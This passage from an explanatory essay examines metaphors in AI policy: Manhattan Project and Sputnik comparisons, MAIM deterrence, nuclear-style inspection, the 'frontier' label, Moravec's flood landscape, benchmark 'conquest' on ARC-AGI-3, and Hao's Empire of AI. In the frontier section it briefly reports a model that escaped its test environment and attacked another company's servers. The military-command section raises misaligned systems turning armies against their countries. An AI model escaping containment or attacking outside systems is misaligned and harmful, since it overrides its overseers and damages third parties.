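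The Trump administration adopted the comparison soon afterwards. Energy secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, on a visit to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the original project enriched uranium. His department posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", as Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* recounts. In November 2025, the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI and government data, and likened its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Apart from that comparison, the mission has little in common with the commission's proposal, which aims to acquire AGI before China does.

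### Sputnik and the missile gap

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The launch shocked Americans because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could probably also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The comparison implies that a rival thought to be behind has turned out to be ahead, and that the United States should respond with a large national effort.

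The aftermath of Sputnik is a good reason to be careful with this comparison. Defence officials and politicians began to warn of a "missile gap", believing that the Soviet Union had, or soon would have, far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about Soviet missile production. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and it helped him win. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the gap favoured the United States, which had dozens of intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Kennedy's administration still went ahead with a huge build-up.

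The analysts who argued that there was a missile gap had good evidence of the Soviet Union's capabilities but poor evidence of its plans. The Soviet Union could build a rocket powerful enough to cross the world, and with enough effort it could probably have built hundreds. The analysts wrongly concluded that it was doing so. The first Soviet missile was clumsy to launch, and Soviet leaders chose to wait for a better one.

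Something similar can happen with AI. DeepSeek's model showed that a Chinese company could build a reasoning model close to America's best, but not that the Chinese government had decided to race to AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters in 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's full 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that America race to it. That same month, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned that America faced a "compute gap". Parrack estimated in 2026 that America was far ahead in compute.

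Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival's progress. In the summer of 1949, American analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb by 1953, but it tested one that August. Kuiken advised his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. This is a sensible way to plan for the worst, but it isn't evidence of what China is doing. If the agencies found no Chinese race to AGI, someone who followed this advice could conclude that they had missed it.

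The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, though Germany was hardly competing. Leo Szilard and many of the other scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. An opinion piece in Common Dreams points out that the German threat had largely faded by the time the project was fully under way. Work continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, which shows that a project started in response to a threat can outlast it. Szilard's petition that July, which 70 scientists signed, asked the United States not to use the bomb unless Japan had been given a chance to surrender and had refused.

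Threat stories can also be profitable. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) describes historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, about Cold War experts who advised the government and publicly promoted arms control while privately working for weapons makers. Matias finds many parallels with AI policy in 2026. Scale AI, for example, had won a $249 million defence contract before Wang's advertisement appeared. A financial interest in a threat is a reason to ask for better evidence from the people who hold it, but it doesn't show whether the threat is real.

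### Where the match holds

The table compares the original Manhattan Project with AI development in 2026.

| Feature | Manhattan Project | AI development | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The US government, which owned the result | Mostly private companies and their investors | Poor |
| Secrecy | Strict, but Soviet spies got in | Companies guard their best methods, but publish some research and give some models away | Partial |
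| Single goal | A working bomb | Products, profit, scientific discovery, military uses and AGI | Poor |
| Test of success | A nuclear explosion in July 1945 | No agreed test for AGI | Poor |
| Material bottleneck | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Good, with exceptions |
| Number of builders | One large programme | Several companies in at least two countries | Poor |
| Civilian use | Nuclear power, years later | From the start | Poor |

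Funding is another difference between AI development and the Manhattan Project. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of America's GDP. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion, and American companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. A new Manhattan Project for AI would therefore change who controls the work, and how secretly it proceeds, more than how much money it gets.

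Secrecy would probably be hard to keep. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, so rival teams would stay close behind. Ord concludes that developers shouldn't put off safety work until just before they achieve powerful AI, because they would have very little time to do it. His argument matters for anyone who hopes to win the race and then use the lead to make AI safe. Other researchers in Hatz's review argue that secrecy also damages deliberation inside organisations and the trust countries need to cooperate.

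The lack of a test for AGI is a problem for a programme whose only purpose is to build it first. The explosion in the New Mexico desert made it clear that the atomic bomb worked. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled those minds would meet the first part of the definition but not the second. Congress would be funding a race with no clearly defined finish line, a problem that critics of the race metaphor have also raised.

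The closest match is between chips and uranium. Both are physical, and few suppliers can make the most advanced chips, so governments can restrict them in a way they can't restrict an idea. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, develop this argument and give its limits. Chips aren't radioactive, which makes them harder to detect. And once a developer releases a trained model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can download and copy them, which isn't possible with enriched uranium.

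Comparisons that borrow only one feature of the Manhattan Project can avoid most of these problems. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons are about talent and steady research funding, and that China has learned them better than America. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) compares motives. He searched a history of the bomb for scientists' reasons for building something they thought could wipe out humanity, and found that they sound a lot like those of AI developers today. This comparison depends little on who pays for the work. From it, he infers that if superintelligence is possible, someone will very probably build it, which is a lot to conclude from one case.

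### Who gives the order

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but she also finds something useful in them. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), she argues that analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself.

Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. The company heads decide alone, or nearly alone, when to release a model, and those decisions could eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the nuclear comparison is helpful as far as it draws attention to the danger of giving individuals so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with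 the president's sole authority, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to make the decision.

Gibbons also says that the comparison fails on timing. A nuclear weapon can kill vast numbers of people within half an hour of the order to use it, while the harm from an AI model comes later, when people misuse it, for example to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. This delay is a reason for some hope, since a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, though not one whose weights it has published.

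The safety comparison depends on whether AI is likened to a bomb or a power station. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Chen (2026) quotes a former OpenAI safety lead who prefers the power station comparison and says releases of the most advanced models need "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning." Some of the works that Hatz reviews recommend the nuclear industry's principle of *affirmative safety*, which requires developers to demonstrate that risks are below a set threshold before going ahead. By contrast, the Manhattan Project scientists learned how dangerous their device was by detonating it.

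Gibbons wants to give the US government time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A crash programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, would leave the government less of both.

Nuclear command is also a model for AI in war. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) observes that armies today depend on officers and soldiers who can refuse a plainly illegal order. If autonomous weapons replace them, a single hack, coup or misaligned system could turn a large part of an army against its own country. Torges proposes copying three kinds of nuclear safeguard: proof that an order is genuine, limits on how much of the force any one part of the system can reach, and checks on the order itself, such as requiring a second person's consent. He expects commanders to welcome the measures that protect their control and resist the checks on their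 own orders. The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike has survived decades of objections, which suggests Torges is right.

### The argument that the comparison consoles

The economic historian Adam Tooze objects to the Manhattan Project comparison on different grounds. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that people who feel uncertain look to history and find a story with a reassuring ending. In this case, the story is that the West managed the nuclear arms race and won the Cold War, which makes a new nuclear age sound survivable. He notes that people talk about the Manhattan Project much more than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

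Tooze also complains that the comparison hides where AI comes from. He contrasts "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" with an industry that runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering." Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”*, a Chinese version of his newspaper column on the subject, presents AI as a threat that grew out of the private sector and the business logic behind search engines and advertising. The difference affects how easily anyone could stop development. Tooze repeats a colleague's point that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

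The Manhattan Project also relied on companies, as Kuiken could reply, but it paid them differently. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. None of DuPont's shareholders were counting on plutonium sales, and the government could end the contract when it wanted something else. AI companies also don't assume that governments will decide how to use their models. An essay from the investment firm a16z notes that everyone involved assumed this about nuclear weapons when Oppenheimer, who led Los Alamos, met President Truman after the war.

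The charge that nuclear comparisons are comforting fits Wright and the Department of Energy, who invoke a project that succeeded in a war America won. But the charge doesn't apply to the one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of people in 2023, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, makes nearly the opposite complaint about that statement. It argues that equating AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

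### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

In March 2025, two months after his "AI War" advertisement, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They opposed an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, arguing that China would intervene if America tried to build something that might let it dominate the world.

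The alternative proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), adapts *mutual assured destruction*, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being hit first, so neither could gain by attacking. Suppose that State A tries to build superintelligence alone. State B fears being at its mercy, so it sabotages the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and bombing data centres if nothing else works. State A can do the same to State B. If both understand this, neither has much reason to try building superintelligence alone. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and making America more competitive. Its proponents say that MAIM already describes the great powers' situation.

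One difficulty is that a state has to carry out its threat much earlier under MAIM than under mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power retaliates against an attack that has already happened and is unmistakable. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, when it can't tell from outside whether a data centre is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. It risks either acting too late to stop its rival or attacking another country over a mistake. MAIM therefore looks more like a preventive strike on a country's nuclear programme than like Cold War deterrence.

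*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five essays that bear on this problem. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever it can do. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to succeed may attack. Mueller adds that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations can be hard to trace, which makes them hard to deter. Sarah Kreps thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the danger, since competitors in a hurry cut corners.

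James Fearon questions the fear behind the scheme, arguing that AGI won't let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect them from computer networks. So even a country with an enormous economic lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear power.

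If Fearon is right, China and the United States could each survive coming second, which weakens the case for both racing and sabotage. His argument seriously challenges the idea that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, at least over countries with nuclear weapons. But it has to hold against systems that are much better than any human planner at finding weaknesses, and a government may not want to bet its survival on that. Fearon is more worried about AGI helping individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, which the threat of retaliation between states does little to prevent.

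### What nuclear history offers

Many defenders of the nuclear comparison accept most of the differences in the table. Hatz's central finding is that researchers use the comparison in ways that don't require AI and nuclear weapons to be very alike. The comparison gives them a vocabulary for problems such as deterrence and stability, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because serious people once made similar ones.

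Inspection is the idea that AI proposals most often borrow from nuclear policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman have both pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too different from nuclear technology for nuclear policy to be a sound basis for governing it. Other critics in Hatz's review say that software is much harder to monitor than uranium, and that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules. The more promising version would inspect chips instead of software. Mauricio Baker, who studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification, concluded that verifying compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have managed before, provided that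 governments develop the methods and institutions in time.

In their essay for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more doubtful about traditional arms control. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies might join because governments would pay more for systems that met the standard.

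The history of nuclear treaties is mostly discouraging for AI agreements. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and Benjamin Boudreaux, whose study Hatz summarises, thinks it did so because the plan looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux doubts that a comparable AI agreement is likely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like. His reading of the Baruch Plan supports Salib's claim that China won't sign a deal that keeps it in second place.

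Nuclear history also gives scientists an example of taking responsibility for what they build. Manhattan Project scientists founded the Federation of American Scientists, which published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), in November 1945 on the principle that technical experts have an ethical duty to see that their work is put to good use. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws the same lesson for AI developers, arguing that scientists have considerable influence and so share the moral and political responsibility.

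Both sides of this debate tend to focus on what America and China could agree to. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that domestic governance should come first, and that it is the harder and more urgent task for both AI and nuclear weapons. On that view, a government that can't inspect its own AI companies isn't ready to promise another country that those companies are complying with a treaty.

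## Frontiers, territory and conquest

AI companies call their most capable systems *frontier models*, and people in the field call the companies *frontier labs*. Reporters write that a test has fallen, or that AI has conquered another game. These phrases compare abilities to land. Unlike the metaphor of a race, this one has no finish line, and it implies that AI keeps any ability it has gained.

### How "frontier" became a technical term

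In *Frontier AI* (2023), the language scholar Brigitte Nerlich traced the phrase "frontier AI" through dictionaries and news archives. The Oxford English Dictionary's first example of "frontier" as an adjective for leading technology dates from 1955 and concerns guided missiles. In 1945, the engineer Vannevar Bush had called his plan for American research *Science, the Endless Frontier*. "Frontier AI" began to appear in the news around 2018, often in Chinese sources. China Daily, for example, reported that the science minister wanted experts to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues".

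The phrase became a standard label in 2023. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it held an international summit on the risks of frontier AI. Jack Stilgoe, who studies responsible innovation, complained that OpenAI had coined the term and that the government had let the industry set the agenda. Nerlich's search suggests that OpenAI did not coin it, though Stilgoe's complaint about the agenda could still be right.

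Many people use the word in a plainer sense. In *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a guide for people who work on AI policy, the researcher Ben Garfinkel uses "frontier AI" for systems more advanced than nearly all others at a given time. His definition and the one by Anderljung and colleagues can cover different models. Suppose the best model in the world in January could help a novice make a biological weapon, and ten better models come out by December. The January model is then no longer at the frontier in Garfinkel's sense, but it is still just as dangerous.

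Laws need a firmer definition of the frontier. Three American states and the European Union now have statutes on the most capable general models, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. California's defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a model that qualifies remains a frontier model in law even after others overtake it. American export controls in the 1990s also used a fixed threshold, a speed above which a machine counted as a "high-performance computer", and officials had to update it six times within a decade, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*.

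### Free land and late law

Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, argue that the word "frontier" evokes a story about American expansion. The historian Frederick Jackson Turner told the classic version in *The Significance of the Frontier in American History* (1893). He attributed the country's development to "free land" and the steady movement of settlers into it. In his account, frontier life made people self-reliant and gave them an "antipathy to control", and governments in the East tried and failed to limit settlement. Turner admired much of this but warned that frontier democracy pressed individual liberty "beyond its proper bounds".

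The land wasn't free, because Native nations lived on it. From the 1980s, historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick argued that settlers had used the idea of the frontier to justify taking what they wanted. Sanders and Schneier fear that AI companies will use it too, as a "permission structure" for breaking rules. Their best parallel is the California gold rush. Miners trespassed on public land, yet the authorities let them privately claim the minerals and even use the water. Similarly, AI companies trained their models on copyrighted work and hoped the law would not catch up.

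In early 2024, Sanders and Schneier wrote that no AI company had yet faced a significant penalty for this. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, so the law did arrive, though late, as in Turner's story.

Most of their evidence concerns what companies do, and it doesn't show that the word "frontier" made them do it. Uber and Airbnb, two of their examples, didn't need the word to ignore local taxi and hotel laws. The word is also now used in regulation, which the essay's title wouldn't lead readers to expect. Legislators write extra safety rules for a class of AI systems called frontier models.

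In *Frontier Panic*, Stephanie Wakefield (2026), a geographer who wants more experimentation with AI, argues that safety advocates have turned the frontier from an open edge into a line that nobody should cross. She compares their warnings to a climate scientist's image of a man standing too near the edge of Victoria Falls, and points out that people travel from all over the world to bathe there. In her view, new forms of art and technology appear at such edges, and guardrails can stop them from appearing.

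Wakefield's account of how the word "frontier" changed is convincing. Turner contrasted the American frontier with the European kind, "a fortified boundary line running through dense populations", and the frontier in AI safety rules looks more like the European one. But a swimmer at Victoria Falls mainly risks her own life. Wakefield's essay begins with an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked the servers of another company, which had not chosen to take that risk. A resemblance between fear of AI and fear of climate change also doesn't show that either fear is mistaken.

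Wakefield also corrects the popular frontier story by pointing out that public land systems, land grants, railways and army campaigns helped the frontier advance, even though it ran ahead of the federal government. The history of the West therefore doesn't show that pioneers do best when the government stays away.

### When people only mean "the best models"

An engineer who says "we tested six frontier models" probably isn't thinking of the American West. The Chinese word behind many of the early uses, *qianyan*, means a forward edge and has no connection to it. The policy guide mentions only one person who associated "frontier" with colonialism, and notes that the word is usually well received in Washington, where John F. Kennedy called his programme the New Frontier. Gina Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, nevertheless urges people to reject the term.

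The best-documented case of the history affecting an audience comes from biology. In UW Today's *New book explores frontier metaphor in science* (2014), the rhetoric scholar Leah Ceccarelli describes how the biologist E. O. Wilson promoted cataloguing Brazil's rainforest species as "bioprospecting", a hunt for new treasures. This made a dull job sound thrilling to Americans, but Brazilians heard a plan to mine their country's biological wealth, and Brazil closed its borders to foreign biodiversity researchers. The metaphor was not the only cause, since drug patents gave Brazilians a reason to worry whatever Wilson called his work. Wilson also developed the metaphor at length, which is very different from using "frontier" as a label.

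Ceccarelli (2014), in *Reimagining the Frontier of Science*, finds the frontier metaphor hard to escape, even for people who try. In a 2001 speech on stem cells, George W. Bush described the far side of the frontier as a deadly place, and his opponents eventually used the frontier myth to portray him as hostile to the American way. She advises scientists to keep the metaphor but choose their pioneers more carefully, for example by praising Sacagawea, the interpreter on the Lewis and Clark expedition, instead of its leaders.

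Nobody seems to have tested whether people respond differently to a report on "frontier models" than to the same report on "the most capable models". The experiments on crime metaphors by Thibodeau and Boroditsky and by their critics suggest that any difference would be small. Someone who uses "frontier" only in the technical sense probably conveys little of Turner's idea of the frontier. The word could still steer attention, since a regulator who watches only frontier models may miss a dangerous model that is less capable. It also suggests a single boundary between the abilities AI has mastered and those still out of reach.

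### Moravec's rising water

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) used a more detailed geographic metaphor in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He described human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. He compared improving computers to water slowly flooding this landscape. The water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier and had reached the foothills by 1998. Moravec thought that, at the same rate, it would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

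Height on this map has little to do with how hard people find a task. Evolution made humans very good at skills that long mattered for survival, such as walking and reading faces, but left them poor at long division. Moravec therefore expected the skills people find easiest to be the last ones machines master. The excerpt from his later essay in Edge's *Ripples and Puddles* adds the engineering reason that eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, far more than a chain of reasoning needs.

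The physicist Max Tegmark redrew Moravec's landscape in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). The caption, reproduced in *AI: The Great Flood*, defines height as difficulty for computers. Machines therefore master tasks in order of height by definition, because whatever they do last counts as the highest ground. Moravec's version is more useful because it can be wrong.

Moravec based his timing on the retina, which makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec predicted that a computer this fast would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

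He was close. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2022 for $1,599, or a little under $900 in 1998 money, can do about 83 trillion simple arithmetic operations per second. An operation isn't quite an instruction, and nobody knows whether the retina is representative of the brain, but few technology forecasts from 1998 have held up so well. But cheap hardware didn't bring human-level AI by itself. Developers train the leading models on many thousands of much more expensive chips.

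The predicted order has been less accurate. In 1996 a program proved a sixty-year-old conjecture in algebra, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Theorem proving then remained mostly beyond computers for more than two decades. By 2023 chatbots could converse fluently on almost any subject, which is at least part of social interaction and so belongs near a summit. General AI models began to solve famous open problems in mathematics only later, although Moravec had put theorem proving in the foothills.

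Individual models are uneven too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on puzzles that ordinary people can solve, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem from the 1970s. On the official leaderboard, no leading model got past the first level of one of these puzzle games. When OpenAI let its model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, the model finished all six levels. A map that shows each task as under water or dry can't represent this dependence on software settings.

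*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on tests of this kind, reports no correlation between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for AI. Moravec's theory suggests an inverse relation, in which the skills easiest for people are the hardest for machines. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation paper that introduced the puzzles, offers another explanation of the order of progress. AI reasoning models can automate a field if their training covers its knowledge and a computer can check the answers exactly. Programming and mathematics meet both conditions. In other fields, companies have to pay for the data and the checking, so progress is more like irrigation than a flood, going first where they expect a return.

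### Beating a benchmark

Metaphors of conquest, unlike those of water, imply that the advance is planned. Reporters say that AI has beaten, cracked or conquered a test, which suggests that the remaining challenges are already known and that each success leaves fewer of them. Reporters have also called both chess and the board game Go the last bastion of human intelligence, which implies that the contest ends once AI wins at that game.

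Verbs of conquest fit some results well, because a proved theorem stays proved and no human has regained the lead over computers in chess. They fit tests of general ability much less well, as ARC-AGI-3 shows.

Each ARC-AGI-3 environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so the player has to work them out by trying things. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with first-time human players. The foundation defines "beating" the test as matching human efficiency on average across its private games. People can solve every environment, but in March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1 percent.

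Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one adapted to how OpenAI's models manage memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on the adapted setup the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3 and 100 percent in November, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

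The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on a 99.9 percent score on ARC Prize's games. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not call the model AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. The foundation says its tests measure the gap between current AI and human-level AI, which it calls "definitionally a moving target", and it is already working on the next test.

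A supporter of the conquest metaphor could call this moving the goalposts, and could fairly add that they have to move faster each time, since the first ARC test lasted about five years and the third about six months. But a high score can reflect less general ability than the metaphor suggests. The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for the earlier ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. It concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training, and it believes that training on many similar puzzles has inflated scores on the first two tests.

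Tests closer to paid work show fast progress with a lot left to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, about 16 times the earlier rate, 13 months later.

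For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had just scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3's adapted setup, averaged 65 percent of that standard, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. Counting only outright victories would give the models a score of zero here, which is as misleading as calling ARC-AGI-3 conquered. An assistant that does four-fifths of the work on a good report can save its user a lot of time, or waste it if the missing fifth is hard to spot.

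### Empire of AI

The frontier metaphor makes it easy to forget that someone may already own the land. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes the leading AI companies, above all OpenAI, as modern empires. She argues that they claim resources that belong to others, depend on badly paid labour, control much of the research on their own technology, and justify this by promising to benefit humanity. The book draws on more than 300 interviews, including many with current and former OpenAI employees.

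Hao draws some of her evidence from Kenya, where workers for a contractor read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for its models. Sanders and Schneier, who had already compared AI to a "colonialist enterprise", say the workers earned little more than a dollar an hour. Hao also reports from Chile, where residents of Cerrillos, near Santiago, fought a data centre that Google planned to cool with their drinking water during a drought.

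The Chilean case also led to the best-known criticism of the book. Hao wrote that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's roughly 88,000 residents. In November 2025 the blogger Andy Masley showed that this was too high by a factor of about a thousand because of a unit error, and Hao issued a correction. The residents' complaint is still valid with the corrected figure, but it is similar to one that a town might have about any large factory.

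How well the comparison holds depends on the resource. A data centre uses up water and electricity and occupies land that can't then be farmed, so the likeness to a colonial mine is fairly close. The comparison is weaker for a copied novel, because the author still has the novel, though perhaps fewer readers. The Kenyan workers could legally refuse the job, unlike forced labourers in a colony, even if some had few alternatives. Hao accepts that the companies don't use the open violence of the old empires, which was a large part of what made those empires wrong.

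Calling the companies empires also affects the choice of remedy. Copyright law, minimum wages and water permits could each address one of the harms Hao documents without a theory of empire. But Hao argues that the same few companies are responsible for all of these harms, and that regulating each harm separately leaves the companies' power intact.

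## Heroes, prophets and inevitable progress

Stories about frontiers and empires usually focus on a few people who lead the way, and so does much of what AI companies write about AGI. In the heroic version, a small group goes on a quest to build a thinking machine, though most experts call it impossible. The group approaches a threshold beyond which life will be very different, and brings back either a gift or a catastrophe for all humanity.

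All of these parts appear in texts by OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The AI Now Institute recounts that OpenAI, introducing itself in 2015, found it "hard to fathom" how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do. In 2024, Altman placed humanity at "the doorstep of the next leap in prosperity", at the end of a path "paved with compute, energy, and human will". By June 2025, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he thought humanity was already "past the event horizon" and that the AI industry was building "a brain for the world".

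The heroic story often comes with the claim that AGI is inevitable, but the two are in tension. If the builders matter as much as the story implies, other people could choose differently and AGI might not arrive. A defender can reconcile the claims by saying that someone will build AGI anyway, but that who builds it will affect how soon it comes and how safe it is. This position is coherent, but it is also a form of the argument for racing, and it needs evidence that a rival would build AGI soon.

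### Prometheus and Oppenheimer

In Greek myth, Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humans. Zeus chains him to a rock, where an eagle eats his liver every day. Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin called their 2005 biography of Oppenheimer *American Prometheus*. In 2025, Jeff Bezos became co-chief executive of an AI company called Project Prometheus, and Meta gave the same name to a giant data centre in Ohio. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen complained that the myth haunts our nightmares in updated forms such as Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and Terminator.

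Altman has invited the comparison with Oppenheimer. In 2023 he pointed out to a New York Times reporter that they share a birthday, and paraphrased Oppenheimer's remark that technology happens because it is possible.

The comparison is misleading because Prometheus suffers for his gift, whereas if an AI company causes a disaster, other people will bear most of the harm. It also gives one person credit for the work of many. Oppenheimer ran one laboratory in a project that employed more than 100,000 people. Small groups sometimes matter enormously, and only eight researchers wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. But language models also depend on chip factories, on millions of people's writing, and on workers like the Kenyan labellers Hao describes.

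Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues in *Culture in the Code* that telling such a story can be a way to claim authority. She draws on the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who studied origin myths in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. In these myths, ancestors came out of the ground at particular places, and people used the stories to justify owning land there. Schmer-Galunder thinks founders who call themselves visionary disruptors do something similar. Governments have good reason to consult these founders about the future of the technology they built, but having built it is a poor reason to let them decide that future.

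### Two essays from 2024

A *sociotechnical imaginary* is a shared, publicly performed vision of a desirable future that people expect to reach through technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea by comparing governments. The United States promoted nuclear power as "Atoms for Peace", for example, while South Korea presented it as a route to national development. Unlike a private hope, an imaginary has the support of institutions, and it includes a view of how people ought to live. Once it is well established, people stop noticing its assumptions, and one possible future starts to look like the only one. The term doesn't imply that the vision is false, since South Korea did build a large nuclear industry.

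Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies this idea to AI companies by closely comparing two essays that their chief executives posted on their personal websites. Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, posted on September 23, 2024, is about 1,000 words long. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October and is roughly ten times as long. Barkett examines how each essay builds its argument and finds that both make the same four moves, although he thinks Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist.

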